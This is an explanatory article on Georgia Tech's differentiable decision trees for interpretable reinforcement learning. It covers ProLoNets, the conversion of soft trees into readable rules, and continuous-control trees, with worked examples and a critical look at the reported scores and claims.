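# Matthew Gombolay and Andrew Silva's differentiable decision trees for reinforcement learning

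## Why the lab wanted readable policies, and its first trainable trees (to 2019)

A differentiable decision tree (DDT) is a machine-learning model that branches like a decision tree but learns like a neural network, by making small adjustments to all of its parameters at once. Alberto Suárez and James Lutsko published an early version in 1999 for making predictions from fixed datasets. Twenty years later, Matthew Gombolay and Andrew Silva at the Georgia Institute of Technology applied DDTs to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. Their work on these trees came to focus on agents whose learned behaviour a person can read as if-then rules.

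Gombolay, a roboticist, earned his doctorate in autonomous systems at MIT in 2017 and worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory before joining the Georgia Tech faculty, according to Georgia Tech's *Matthew Gombolay*. He founded and directs the university's Cognitive Optimization and Relational (CORE) Robotics Laboratory, according to his Georgia Tech biography. In an interview for Georgia Tech's *Faces of Research*, he described his field as designing robots that work with people towards shared goals, from building airplanes to playing table tennis. Silva was his student and the first author of the lab's early papers on decision trees.

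### Policies, networks and trees

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings as a list of numbers, called features. It takes an action, receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. Its goal is the highest total reward over time, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) describe two common ways to learn a policy. Q-learning estimates the future reward of each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters after a run so that actions followed by high reward become more probable.

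The lab's usual example is cart pole, a standard test problem in which an agent must keep a pole upright by moving a cart along a line. The state has four features: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent has two actions, left and right.

Most recent systems store the policy in a neural network. The standard kind, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), multiplies the features by learned weights, adds the results, usually applies a nonlinear function to the sums, and repeats this layer by layer. Even a small network for cart pole, with four hidden units, requires computing four weighted sums, then two more, and comparing the last two. In a post in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a series on his website, Silva reported that he tried to trace such a network by hand and gave up after several minutes with the wrong answer. His drawing of the network left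 out the nonlinear functions.

A policy can also take the form of a decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then tests. Each test checks one feature, and each leaf at the end names an action. "If the cart is left of centre, move right; otherwise move left" is a complete tree with one test and two leaves. This tree plays cart-pole poorly, as Silva (2020) acknowledged in *Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees for Reinforcement Learning (And How to Train Them)*. The lab wanted a tree that was about as easy to follow but played nearly as well as the network.

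### The case for reading the whole policy

Silva and colleagues argued for readable policies in fields where errors are dangerous, such as health care and aviation. They wrote that human operators there must be able to follow step-by-step procedures and hold machines accountable, and that a network with millions of parameters is hard to follow. An operator can work through a decision tree like a checklist, and an investigator can later find the test that led to a wrong decision.

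Silva gave more everyday reasons in the opening post of *Interpretable Machine Learning*. He repeated Gombolay's warning that machines nobody understands may behave in dangerous and unexpected ways, and applied it to robots that work beside people in firefighting or search and rescue. He also imagined an emergency-room triage robot that orders staff to take a patient in at once and explains that the man has abdominal pain, a high fever and nausea, and so probably appendicitis. The staff could check and teach that explanation, but they would learn nothing from the order alone.

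The appendicitis message, though, explains a decision without showing the mechanism that made it. In the next post of *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Silva argued against depending on such explanations. People may need dozens of them to get a sense of the model, and even then they will probably fail to predict what it does with new cases. At worst, a system could base a decision on race or gender and leave that out of the explanation. Here he drew on Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who urges people to use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones.

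Paleja, Chen and colleagues gave the lab's fullest version of the argument later, in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023). They argue that an explanation of a policy may be inaccurate, or accurate only in one region of the possible states, so a person who relies on it forms a false picture of the policy. A tree, they argue, is valid in every state because it is the policy itself. They also object to distillation, which means training a readable model to imitate a neural network that has already learned the task, because the resulting tree only approximates the network.

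How serious that complaint is depends on which of the two models engineers deploy. If they deploy the network and use the distilled tree to explain it, the mismatch is a safety problem, because the tree can be wrong about the network in the situations that matter most. If they deploy the tree, it is an exact description of the policy in use, but any errors in the imitation change its performance, often for the worse. The lab's early trees are open to a similar complaint, because converting a trained DDT into readable rules also changes the policy.

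A more basic doubt is whether people can read the trees at all. Silva gave the example of a tree with a thousand nodes, which nobody can hold in mind, however clear each test is. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) likewise accept that very deep trees are hard to understand and to work through by hand, and they call a tree interpretable only if it is sparse. The features also have to mean something to the reader. Silva admitted that a test such as "pole angle > −0.41" conveys little at first sight, even in a tree that solves cart pole almost perfectly, and cart pole has just four features, all named physical quantities. The lab's case therefore covers small trees with meaningful features, and whether such trees can do difficult jobs has to be tested by experiment.

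### Why gradient descent fails on an ordinary tree

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program computes how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error. This works only if a slight change in a parameter makes a slight change in the output.

An ordinary tree doesn't meet that condition. Suppose a node tests whether the cart's position exceeds 0, and the cart is at 2. Raising the threshold to 0.1 or 1.9 doesn't change the result, so the slope is zero and gradient descent has no direction to follow. When the threshold crosses 2, the output jumps, and the slope there is undefined. Gradient descent can't adjust the choice of feature either, because a test on position can't change gradually into a test on angle.

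The usual tree-building algorithms don't use gradients, but take a fixed batch of examples and choose the best split one node at a time. This works poorly for reinforcement learning because the data change as the agent improves and its policy reaches states that the old one did not reach. Earlier researchers either grew trees incrementally or rebuilt them from scratch on each new batch. Silva and colleagues objected that rebuilding is inefficient in realistic problems and is not guaranteed to converge.

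Suárez and Lutsko (1999), in *Globally optimal fuzzy decision trees for classification and regression*, had found a way round the jump. They built a tree by the usual method, kept its skeleton, and replaced each yes-or-no test with a smooth function, the sigmoid. In the notation that Silva and colleagues use, the output of a node is

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(βᵀx − φ)))

Here x is the list of features and β is a list of weights, one for each feature. The product βᵀx is the weighted sum of the features, φ is the threshold for that sum, and α sets how steeply the function rises. The result lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the probability that the test comes out true. It is 0.5 when the sum equals the threshold. When the sum exceeds the threshold by 2, the result is 0.88 with α = 1 and more than 0.999 with α = 5. As α grows without limit, the curve approaches the step function of an ordinary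 tree.

Every input now goes down every branch to some degree. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the tree's output is the sum of all the leaves, each weighted by its probability. Consider a tree with three tests and four leaves. If the top test has probability 0.9, the test on its true side 0.8 and the test on its false side 0.3, the leaves receive these weights:

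- true, true: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- true, false: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- false, true: 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03
- false, false: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07

The weights add up to 1, and a small change in any α, β or φ changes them slightly, so gradient descent can adjust the whole tree to reduce a single measure of error. The correction to a node's threshold contains the factor μ(1 − μ), which is largest at the threshold and shrinks towards zero far from it, so inputs near the threshold affect it most.

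Smoothing makes a tree harder to read. Suárez and Lutsko described their trees as still easy to interpret, but two years later, in *Backpropagation in Decision Trees for Regression*, Medina-Chico, Suárez and Lutsko (2001) conceded that smooth trees lose some interpretability because no single leaf is responsible for a prediction. A test on a weighted sum of many features is also harder to understand than a test on one feature.

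### ProLoNets: starting from a person's rules

The lab's first use of such a tree in reinforcement learning was to put human rules into an agent. Silva and Gombolay put the method online in February 2019 as *Neural-encoding Human Experts' Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning* and called the trees ProLoNets, short for propositional logic nets. The conference version, *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, followed in 2021. Their starting point was that reinforcement learning normally begins with random behaviour, although people often already know a passable strategy. A person can easily write a strategy into a tree, because each rule corresponds to one node, but cannot write one into the weights of an MLP.

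In their cart-pole example, they translate a person's rule, "if the cart is right of centre, move left; otherwise move right", into a decision node and two leaves. Position is the first feature and the centre is 0, so the node gets the weights [1, 0, 0, 0] and the threshold 0. The leaf on the true side gets [1, 0], meaning all probability on "left", and the leaf on the false side gets [0, 1].

Suppose the state is [2, 1, 0, 3] and α = 1. The weighted sum is 2, and its sigmoid is 0.88. The output is 0.88 × [1, 0] + 0.12 × [0, 1] = [0.88, 0.12], so the agent moves left with probability 0.88 and right with probability 0.12. As Silva and Gombolay describe it, the method also passes this output through a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities, but their worked example skips that step. With the softmax, the probabilities would be about 0.68 and 0.32, so the agent would follow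 the person's rule noticeably less closely.

Policy-gradient training then improves on the rule. In the same example, leaving the softmax aside, the probability of "left" rises with each of the node's four weights at a rate of 0.88 × 0.12 times the matching feature, or about 0.21, 0.10, 0 and 0.31. If moving left in this state turns out well, training raises the weight on position, and it raises the weight on the pole's angular speed even more. The agent can then use angular speed, which the person never mentioned, but the node now blends several features, and a reader can no longer recover a plain rule from it without further conversion.

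A tree made from a few rules may also be too small for a good policy, so Silva and Gombolay let it grow. The agent keeps two copies of its tree. The shallow copy chooses the actions. The deeper copy replaces each leaf with a new test and two new leaves, all with random starting values. After every episode, the agent updates both copies and compares their leaves by entropy, a measure of how evenly a leaf spreads its probability over the actions. A leaf at [0.5, 0.5] has the highest entropy possible for two actions, and one at [0.9, 0.1] has about half as much. The agent adopts a new test when its leaves are clearly more decisive, or lower in entropy, than the leaf they would replace. This protects the person's strategy from untrained random branches, but it treats decisiveness as a sign of quality even though a decisive leaf can favor the wrong action.

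Silva and Gombolay tested ProLoNets on cart pole, a lunar-landing task and two modified tasks from the strategy game StarCraft II. The trees outperformed both MLPs and recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. The gap was widest in the larger StarCraft task, where none of the other learning agents won a game against even the easiest built-in opponent. Much of that advantage must come from the rules, since a network that starts at random may never find the long sequence of moves needed to win. ProLoNets also found better policies than methods that use imitation or other forms of prior knowledge, which is a fairer comparison because those methods receive human help too.

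People who knew the domains supplied the strategies in those tests. To find out whether others could do so, Silva and Gombolay had 15 untrained participants specify policies, turned these into ProLoNets, and measured the reward before and after reinforcement learning. They reported a gain over baseline agents of more than 80% before training (p < 0.001) and more than 60% after it (p = 0.011), but their median scores suggest a smaller gain before training and a larger one after. Rewards in the task were negative, so scores nearer zero are better. The medians were −23 against the baseline's −87 before training and −7.9 against −52 afterwards, which makes the shortfall about 74% smaller at the start and about 85% smaller at the end. Both sets of figures show that the participants' rules gave the agents a lead that training did not erase, though 15 people are too few to estimate its size precisely.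 Silva and Gombolay did not ask the participants to read the rules as changed by training.

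## The 2020 paper: training the tree and turning it into rules

ProLoNets start from a person's rules, which training then blurs. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees Applied to Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) instead trained a DDT without human rules and then converted it into an ordinary tree that a person can read. The lab later named this conversion crispification, because it turns a soft tree, in which every leaf contributes to the output, into a crisp one with a single path for each input. An earlier version of the work, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees* (Jimenez Rodriguez, Killian and colleagues, 2019), differs in its training method and some of its results.

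### Q-learning or policy gradient

To choose a learning method, the team studied a problem small enough to solve by hand. It has four states in a row. The agent receives a reward of 1 in states 2 and 3, while states 1 and 4 give a penalty of −1 and end the run. Each run starts in state 3 and lasts at most four steps, and the agent can move left or right. The best policy is to move right from state 2 and left from state 3, which keeps the agent in the middle. With a discount factor of 0.95, this policy earns 3.71, compared with 1.05 for always moving left and 0.05 for always moving right.

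A tree with one test can hold the best policy: if the state's number is above the threshold φ, move left; otherwise move right. The team fixed the leaves at their best values and calculated how each method would move φ from every possible starting point. For each step of a run, the corrections are proportional to

Q-learning: [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)] × ∂Q(s, a)/∂φ

Policy gradient: (discounted reward from this step on) × ∂ log π(s, a)/∂φ

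Here r is the reward, s and a are the current state and action, s′ is the next state, and π(s, a) is the probability the policy gives to the action. The bracketed term in the Q-learning formula is a prediction error, the difference between the tree's old estimate and a newer one that includes the reward just received. Training stops changing the tree when the corrections add up to zero.

The ideal threshold for a soft tree seems to be 2.5, halfway between the two middle states. Q-learning has five points where the correction is zero, only one at 2.5. In a post on his website, *Learning Differentiable Decision Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Silva described the other four as bad places where training would stop. Policy gradient has one such point, near 2.465.

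The Q-learning formula shows how training can move a threshold the wrong way. Suppose that φ is 3.3 and the steepness α is 10, so the agent usually moves right from state 3, into the penalty. The tree's estimate for that move is 3.54. The newer estimate is the reward of 1 plus 0.95 times the tree's best value for state 4. The tree has only two leaves, and state 4 falls on the side whose leaf holds the value of state 3, which is 3.71. The newer estimate is therefore 4.52. Because this is higher than the tree's estimate for the bad move, Q-learning raises the threshold further from 2.5. The penalty comes one step later and doesn't bring the threshold back down.

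The best threshold is slightly closer to 2 than to 3, so policy gradient's small distance from 2.5 is not an error. In a four-step run, a wrong move in state 3 can reduce the total reward at the first and third steps, but a wrong move in state 2 can do so only at the second, because the fourth move earns nothing more. With the rewards above, errors in state 3 lose about twice as much reward as errors in state 2. For α = 10, this puts the best threshold at about 2.5 − (ln 2)/20, or 2.465. In a crisp tree the difference has no effect, since every threshold between 2 and 3 gives the same policy.

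Silva's post tells anyone who trains DDTs by reinforcement learning to use policy gradients. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues wrote more cautiously that policy gradient is not always superior, and that Q-learning shows weaknesses even on a toy problem. Their caution is justified, because in real training the leaves change along with the threshold, and a larger tree could give state 4 its own leaf, which would remove the mistake described above. They also trained all their reinforcement-learning trees by policy gradient, so their experiments don't compare it with Q-learning.

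There is still a broader reason to expect the advice to hold for small trees. A tree usually needs more leaves to represent a Q-function, which gives the value of each action, than a policy, which only has to give the best one. This matters only when the tree itself stores the Q-values. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning-based Home Energy Management Systems using Differentiable Decision Trees* (2024) avoids the problem by using DDPG, in which a separate network learns the Q-values and the tree only chooses the actions.

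### From soft tree to crisp tree

Once training is over, the conversion takes four steps:

1. At each node, keep the feature with the largest weight and drop the others.
2. Divide the node's threshold by that weight, so that the test applies to the feature itself.
3. Replace the sigmoid with a yes-or-no test.
4. At each leaf, keep only the action with the highest value.

For example, a soft node with two features, weights [2, 1], a threshold of 1 and a steepness of 1 computes the probability of "true" as the sigmoid of 2x₁ + x₂ − 1. The crisp version keeps only the first feature, which has the larger weight, so its test is 2x₁ > 1, or x₁ > 0.5. For the input [0.2, 3], the weighted sum is 0.4 + 3 − 1 = 2.4, so the soft node gives "true" a probability of 0.92, but the crisp node returns "false" because 0.2 is less than 0.5.

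The two nodes give different results because the feature with the largest weight doesn't always have the most influence. The second feature has half the weight of the first, but its value is 15 times as large. This is likely when features are on different scales. In cart pole, for instance, the pole's angle stays within about 0.21 radians during play, while its angular velocity has no fixed limit.

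Even a tree that tests one feature per node can change its behaviour when its soft tests are converted to crisp, true-or-false ones. Suppose the top test comes out true with probability 0.6 and leads to a second test, also true with probability 0.6. If both are true, the action is left; the other two leaves give right. The soft tree moves left with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and right with probability 0.64. The crisp tree follows the more likely branch at each test, so it always moves left. Such errors can build up as a tree gets deeper. Paleja and colleagues later criticised the conversion for producing a tree inconsistent with the original, but the rule of keeping each node's most heavily weighted feature is still used, for example in *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025).

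Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues had tried to narrow the gap between the trained tree and its crisp version during training. They waited until the reward levelled off and then added a penalty that pushed each node towards a single feature. They also converted the tree at every iteration to see how the crisp version performed. In their tests, conversion also lowered performance on two of three classification datasets, so reinforcement learning is not the only source of the loss. The area under the precision-recall curve, which has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.79 on breast-cancer diagnosis and from 0.77 to 0.66 on tic-tac-toe endgames, but was almost unchanged, at about 0.61, on caesarean sections.

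The 2020 paper also includes a rule list, a lopsided tree in which every "true" branch leads directly to an action and every "false" branch leads to the next test. It reads as "if this, do A; otherwise, if that, do B". A balanced tree with eight leaves needs three tests for any input, whereas a list of eight rules may need all eight, but the reader has only one sequence of tests to follow. In the soft version, later rules tend to get less weight, so training adjusts them more slowly. If every test is at 0.5, the first rule gets half the weight and the fourth gets one sixteenth.

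### What the trees scored

Silva and colleagues tested their trees on four tasks. In cart pole, the agent earns one point for each step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. In lunar lander, the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. In the wildfire task, drones track two fires, and each drone's features are its distance from each fire and whether it is the closest drone to that fire. The fourth task is a small StarCraft II battle in which the agent hunts down enemy units called zerglings.

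The paper's abstract says that the approach "equals or outperforms a neural network on all domains". This is true of the soft trees. They reached 500 on cart pole, as the MLP did, and 97.9 on lunar lander against the MLP's 87.7, and they at least matched it on the other two tasks. But the crisp trees, the ones that a person can read, had mixed results:

| Task | Crisp tree | MLP |
|---|---:|---:|
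| Cart pole | 499.5 | 500 |
| Lunar lander | −88 | 87.7 |
| Wildfire tracking | −36.4 | −86.7 |
| StarCraft II | 4.2 | 6.6 |

Conversion barely lowered the score on cart pole, but on lunar lander it lowered the average by about 186 points, to −88. According to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the documentation for the current version of the task, a safe landing earns 100 points, a crash loses 100, and a run counts as a solution at 200 or more. The crisp tree's average suggests that it seldom landed safely. The soft tree beat the MLP, but the MLP was a weak baseline, and both also scored well below 200.

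The crisp tree's clear success was on wildfire tracking, where it lost less than half as many points as the MLP. The lab did not release the task with its code, so outsiders can't easily check this result. On StarCraft, both scores were low. *StarCraft II* (2017) introduced the battle as a research task and reported average scores of 4 for random actions, 46 for a human tester and 61 for a grandmaster. Those players had different inputs and actions from the lab's agents, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little sign that either the crisp tree or the MLP had learned to play well.

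Silva and colleagues tried MLPs of several sizes and found that the best one on cart pole and lunar lander had no hidden layer. Such a network calculates one weighted sum for each action and compares them. The best soft tree on cart pole had two leaves, which means it made a single test on one weighted sum. The two models are nearly the same, so it isn't surprising that they scored equally. On the two harder tasks, the best MLPs had eight layers, but each hidden layer had only as many units as there were input features. For wildfire tracking that means six units per layer, and deep networks that narrow are often hard to train. The comparison shows that soft trees can match these particular networks, but not that they can match the best network for each task.

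Chance also affects the scores. In the notes to its code, *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in RL*, the CORE Robotics Lab warns of "high-variability" in both soft and crisp policies and supplies a script that searches the saved models for the best ones. Someone who trains a single tree may well get a worse result. In the 2019 version, the best crisp tree for lunar lander beat the best MLP by 33%, whereas the 2020 crisp tree lost badly to the MLP. The penalty during training may have helped the 2019 tree, but Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues had also kept the best of many trees based on ten test runs each, and they conceded that a tree could have done well by luck.

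### The "7x" and "3x" claims

The abstract also reports average rewards up to seven times as high as those of a "batch-trained decision tree". To make this baseline for cart pole, Silva recorded a trained network's actions over 15 perfect runs and fitted an ordinary tree to them with standard software. His summary for the lab's website gives average rewards of about 60 for the baseline and 499 for the crisp tree, which is about eight times as high. He said the lab doesn't train ordinary trees directly "because they're very bad".

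The experiment shows that copying a few expert runs is a poor way to build a policy, but not that ordinary trees are bad policies. The lab's own crisp tree is an ordinary tree, and it scored 499. The fitted tree was never trained by attempting the task. It was fitted only to states that an expert reaches, so one mistake could put it in a state for which it had no example. Fifteen perfect runs contain very few near-falls, which is when a cart-pole agent most needs guidance.

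The paper's other figure, a threefold advantage, is a ratio of two negative scores and means very little, because adding a constant to every score changes the ratio. For example, if two policies score −30 and −90, the ratio is three. Adding 100 points to both gives 70 and 10, a sevenfold advantage, while subtracting 100 gives −130 and −190, a ratio of about 1.5, even though the policies and the gap between them haven't changed.

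Silva's advice was more modest than the abstract's claims. He wrote, "If you want pure performance: go for a neural network," and recommended the tree to people who want to be able to read the policy.

### Reading an extracted policy

The cart-pole tree is the lab's main example of a policy that a person can read. One of its tests is pole angle > −0.41, which Silva admitted conveys little at first sight. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* gives the angle in radians and ends the run when the pole leans more than about 0.21 either way. If the tree uses the same units, this test is true in every state where the agent has to act, so the tree never takes the false branch.

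The other extracted policies also contain parts that do nothing. Before pruning, the cart-pole tree has two tests that each lead to the same action whether true or false, and the wildfire and StarCraft trees have one each. In the lunar-lander rule list, many rules can never apply because earlier rules already cover their cases. For example, a rule for heights above 5 metres is useless after a rule for heights above 2 metres. Silva and colleagues pruned the versions in the main part of the paper.

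Dead branches lengthen the tree and may mislead a reader who assumes every rule has a purpose, but anyone who knows a feature's range can find them with simple arithmetic. A similar check is hard to do on the weights of a large network.

### The study with 15 people

Silva and colleagues then tested whether people find the crisp models easier to use. Fifteen participants each received drawings of a decision tree, a rule list and an MLP, and used them to work out by hand what each model would output for a given set of input values. The team timed them and asked them to rate statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a scale from 1 (very strongly disagree) to 7 (very strongly agree).

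Participants rated the tree and the rule list as significantly more interpretable than the network (F(2,28) = 19.12, p < 0.001). The F statistic compares the differences between the three models' ratings with the variation that remains after accounting for each person's tendency to rate high or low, so a value near 1 would suggest no real difference. Participants also finished much faster with the tree and the list than with the network.

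The team had planned to use a network that had learned cart pole in the study, but its diagram was so complicated, even without a hidden layer, that they replaced it with a simplified network in which each unit used a single input and the weights were binary. They argued that the change favored the network. That is right for ease of reading, since people who struggled with the simple version would probably have struggled more with the real one. But it meant that participants never compared two working policies. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Silva wrote that a network simplified in this way would perform terribly at cart pole.

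The task also favours trees because it involves calculating an output by hand. A computer can instantly calculate a network's output. An operator or investigator instead needs to predict how a robot will behave over a whole run, notice that a rule is wrong, or decide when to step in. Someone could trace every branch of the cart-pole tree correctly and still not know why it keeps the pole up. The study measured how quickly people could follow small models and how clear they found them, but didn't test those harder tasks.

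## Training the tree in its readable form, 2020 to 2023

By 2022 the lab was criticizing its own conversion method. Paleja and colleagues wrote that crispification after training gives a readable tree that is "inconsistent with the original DDT". Paleja's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Human-Robot Collaboration*, includes the criticism under the heading "Weaknesses of Prior Work with Differentiable Decision Trees".

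The evidence came from continuous control, where an action is a quantity, such as a steering angle, rather than a choice from a short list. The team adapted the DDT by putting numbers at its leaves, trained it, and converted it with the earlier method. Scores fell on all six tasks. On inverted pendulum, a relative of cart pole in which the agent sets the force on the cart, the score fell from the maximum of 1,000 to 5. On lane keeping, in which the agent steers a car along a curving lane, it fell from 464.7 to −43,526.

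The pendulum result exaggerates how much conversion hurts performance. The team looked for the smallest tree that could do the task, and a soft tree needed only one test on a weighted sum of four features. After conversion, that tree tested one feature and chose between two pushes, which gave it very little control over the pole. A tree trained in crisp form, also with fixed outputs, needed 32 leaves to score 984. Lane keeping is a fairer comparison because both trees had 16 leaves and 61 parameters. The one trained in crisp form scored 374.2.

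Conversion doesn't always lower accuracy. In *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*, Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019) trained trees to imitate how different people schedule tasks, using a set of learned numbers to represent each person's habits. Conversion cut accuracy from 88.2% to 77.7% on a taxi task but raised it from 96.1% to 99.7% on a synthetic scheduling task. These trees had a separate threshold and importance score for every feature at every node, which made it easier to keep one feature and drop the rest.

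### Crisp tests during training

From the start of training, the lab's replacement, the Interpretable Continuous Control Tree (ICCT), converts every node to a crisp test before each action, using the same steps as in 2020. The agent therefore earns its rewards with the readable tree, so no performance gap can appear between the trained tree and the readable one.

A yes-or-no test has no useful slope, so gradient descent needs a substitute. Paleja and colleagues use the straight-through trick, which combines the crisp result of a test with its soft version:

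output = crisp + soft − (copy of soft)

The two soft terms cancel, so the output equals the crisp result. But when the program computes gradients, it treats the copy as a constant. The crisp term has no gradient either, so only the soft term's gradient remains.

Suppose a node has weights [2, 1], a threshold of 1 and a steepness of 1, and the state is [2, 3]. The first weight is larger, so the program computes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The sigmoid of 3 is 0.95, but the tree rounds this to 1 and follows the true branch. The gradient still includes the sigmoid's slope there, 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, so training can move the threshold. The program chooses the feature in the same way. A softmax turns the weights 2 and 1 into shares of 0.73 and 0.27, and the program rounds these to 1 and 0 but passes back the gradient of the shares. Training can therefore raise the second weight, and once it overtakes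 the first, the node tests the second feature instead.

The borrowed gradient is an approximation, so it may not point towards a better crisp tree. Small changes to the method can greatly reduce performance. When the team added random noise to the choices with a common technique called Gumbel-Softmax, the average score of a simple ICCT fell from 190.1 to 113.2 on lunar lander and from 437.6 to −853.4 on lane keeping.

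The other new part of an ICCT is the linear controller at each leaf, a formula that adds a constant to a weighted sum of a few features. A crisp tree with a fixed number at each leaf can produce only as many different actions as it has leaves, which is a handicap in steering. The designer decides how many features each formula may use, and training picks which ones with the same trick.

### One rule from the lunar-lander tree

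Paleja and colleagues published an ICCT for a version of lunar lander in which the agent sets the power of the engines. Each formula uses one feature. The leftmost path through the tree amounts to this rule:

> If the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 m/s, and the angular velocity is above 0, set the main engine to 2.1 × tilt + 0.2 and the side engines to 9.8 × tilt − 0.5.

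For an upright lander, the rule gives 0.2 for the main engine and −0.5 for the side engines. At a tilt of 0.1 radians, it gives 0.41 for the main engine and 0.48 for the side engines. A reader can see that the side engines respond to tilt almost five times as strongly as the main engine, and an engineer could change a threshold by hand. It is much harder to tell whether 9.8 is a good value for the side engines' tilt coefficient. Paleja and colleagues concede that end users may need further help interpreting continuous outputs.

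Trees of this kind averaged 190.1 on lunar lander, just short of the 200 needed for success. With eight leaves, the average rose to 258.4 with two features per formula, 275.8 with three and 300.5 with all eight. Adding leaves while keeping two features helped only slightly. On inverted pendulum, trees with eight leaves and one feature, four leaves and two features, and two leaves and three features all reached 1,000, so the designer can trade leaves for features. But on a traffic task with a figure-8 track, the score fell from 1,088.6 with two features to 994.1 with all 28.

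### Scores on six tasks

The driving tasks other than lane keeping come from a traffic simulator in which the agent controls one car and tries to keep traffic flowing smoothly. The single-lane ring has 21 other cars, the multi-lane ring adds lane changes, and the figure-8 has a crossing in the middle.

The team compared ICCTs with MLPs of three sizes and with trees distilled from the largest MLP. The better distillation method was DAgger. The tree acts, the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree reached, and the program refits the tree to the enlarged set of examples. This avoids the main weakness of the tree that the lab fitted to expert runs in 2020. The scores are averages over five training runs:

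| Task | Converted DDT | DAgger tree | ICCT, fixed outputs | ICCT, two features per leaf | Best MLP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 | 776.6 | 984.0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lunar lander | −451.6 | 184.7 | 192.4 | 258.4 | 298.5 |
| Lane keeping | −43,526 | 395.2 | 374.2 | 458.5 | 478.2 |
| Single-lane ring | 68.1 | 121.5 | 120.5 | 121.9 | 121.8 |
| Multi-lane ring | 664.5 | 1,249.4 | 1,271.7 | 1,280.4 | 1,239.5 |
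| Figure-8 | 322.9 | 1,113.8 | 1,003.8 | 1,088.6 | 1,104.3 |

Paleja and colleagues claim gains of up to 33% over the baselines in driving and a 300- to 600-fold reduction in parameters. Both figures come from the multi-lane ring, and both depend on a favorable comparison. The best ICCT there, with three features per leaf, scored 1,280.8. The MLPs, from smallest to largest, scored 646.4, 1,239.5 and 1,011.9. The ICCT's gain is 33% over their average but only about 3% over the best of them. The parameter reduction is relative to the largest MLP, which had 83,458 parameters. The best-scoring MLP had 3,266, about 12 times the ICCT's 269.

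They also claim that ICCTs match or beat large networks on every task. On lunar lander and lane keeping, this holds only for ICCTs whose formulas use all the features, which scored 300.5 and 476.6. Each leaf of the lane keeping tree is a weighted sum of 12 features, which few people could judge by eye.

The distilled trees performed better against the ICCTs than the headline claims suggest. On the figure-8, the DAgger tree beat every ICCT and had only 46 parameters. Among trees with fixed outputs, DAgger and the ICCT each led on three tasks, though two of those gaps are too small to mean much. The ICCT led on most tasks when it had formulas at its leaves. The team didn't give the distilled trees such formulas, so the results don't show how much of that lead came from direct training and how much from the formulas. A practical drawback of DAgger is that someone must first train a good network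 for the tree to imitate.

### A simulated highway

For a more realistic test, the team modelled a stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan. The agent's car enters by the first ramp and has to leave by the last. The agent sets the acceleration and steering from 19 features, most of them the distances and speeds of nearby cars. The team compared five ICCTs and three MLPs over ten drives each. The simulator prevents collisions, so the team counted any braking harder than 10 m/s² as a collision.

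An ICCT with four leaves, two features per leaf and 49 parameters earned the highest average reward, 910.9, with no collisions, hard braking or unsafe lane changes. The middle-sized MLP, with 862 parameters, was equally safe and earned 901.3. The largest MLP had one collision and braked hard twice.

The four other ICCTs were less safe, making between 7 and 30 unsafe lane changes each. The 30 made by one of them was the most of any of the eight models. Reward did not reliably indicate whether a policy was safe. The smallest MLP, for example, earned the second-highest reward but made 13 unsafe lane changes.

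### Checking a tree's outputs

A crisp tree makes it easy to check, for example, whether the car could ever accelerate at more than 5 m/s² with a person less than 5 metres away. Each test splits the range of one feature in two, so each leaf covers a box, with an interval for every feature. A program can walk through the tree once, work out the boxes and discard those that don't include distances under 5 metres.

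In each remaining box, the leaf's formula rises or falls steadily with every feature, so its extreme values lie at the ends of the intervals. In the lunar-lander rule above, for example, a tilt between −0.1 and 0.1 radians means a main-engine output between −0.01 and 0.41. Paleja and colleagues call this verification in linear time because the time needed grows in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of features. But the number of nodes can double with each extra level of the tree, so the check is fast mainly for shallow trees. The same kind of question about a neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

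The team also wanted to find the smallest change to an input that would push the output outside an acceptable range. Their printed formula mistakenly takes the smallest change over all the features. An input must pass every test on the way to a leaf, so the formula should take the largest required change instead. Correcting this doesn't affect the running time.

These checks cover one decision at a time, and a series of acceptable decisions can still end in a crash. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. It could obey the 5-metre rule in every state and still hit someone because it began to brake too late. To prove a whole drive safe, an engineer also needs a model of how the car and the surrounding traffic move, and must follow all the possible states step by step. If those states spread over all the leaves of an eight-leaf tree, there are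 64 possible sequences of leaves after two steps and 512 after three. Paleja and colleagues left safety guarantees to future work.

### What people could do with the trees

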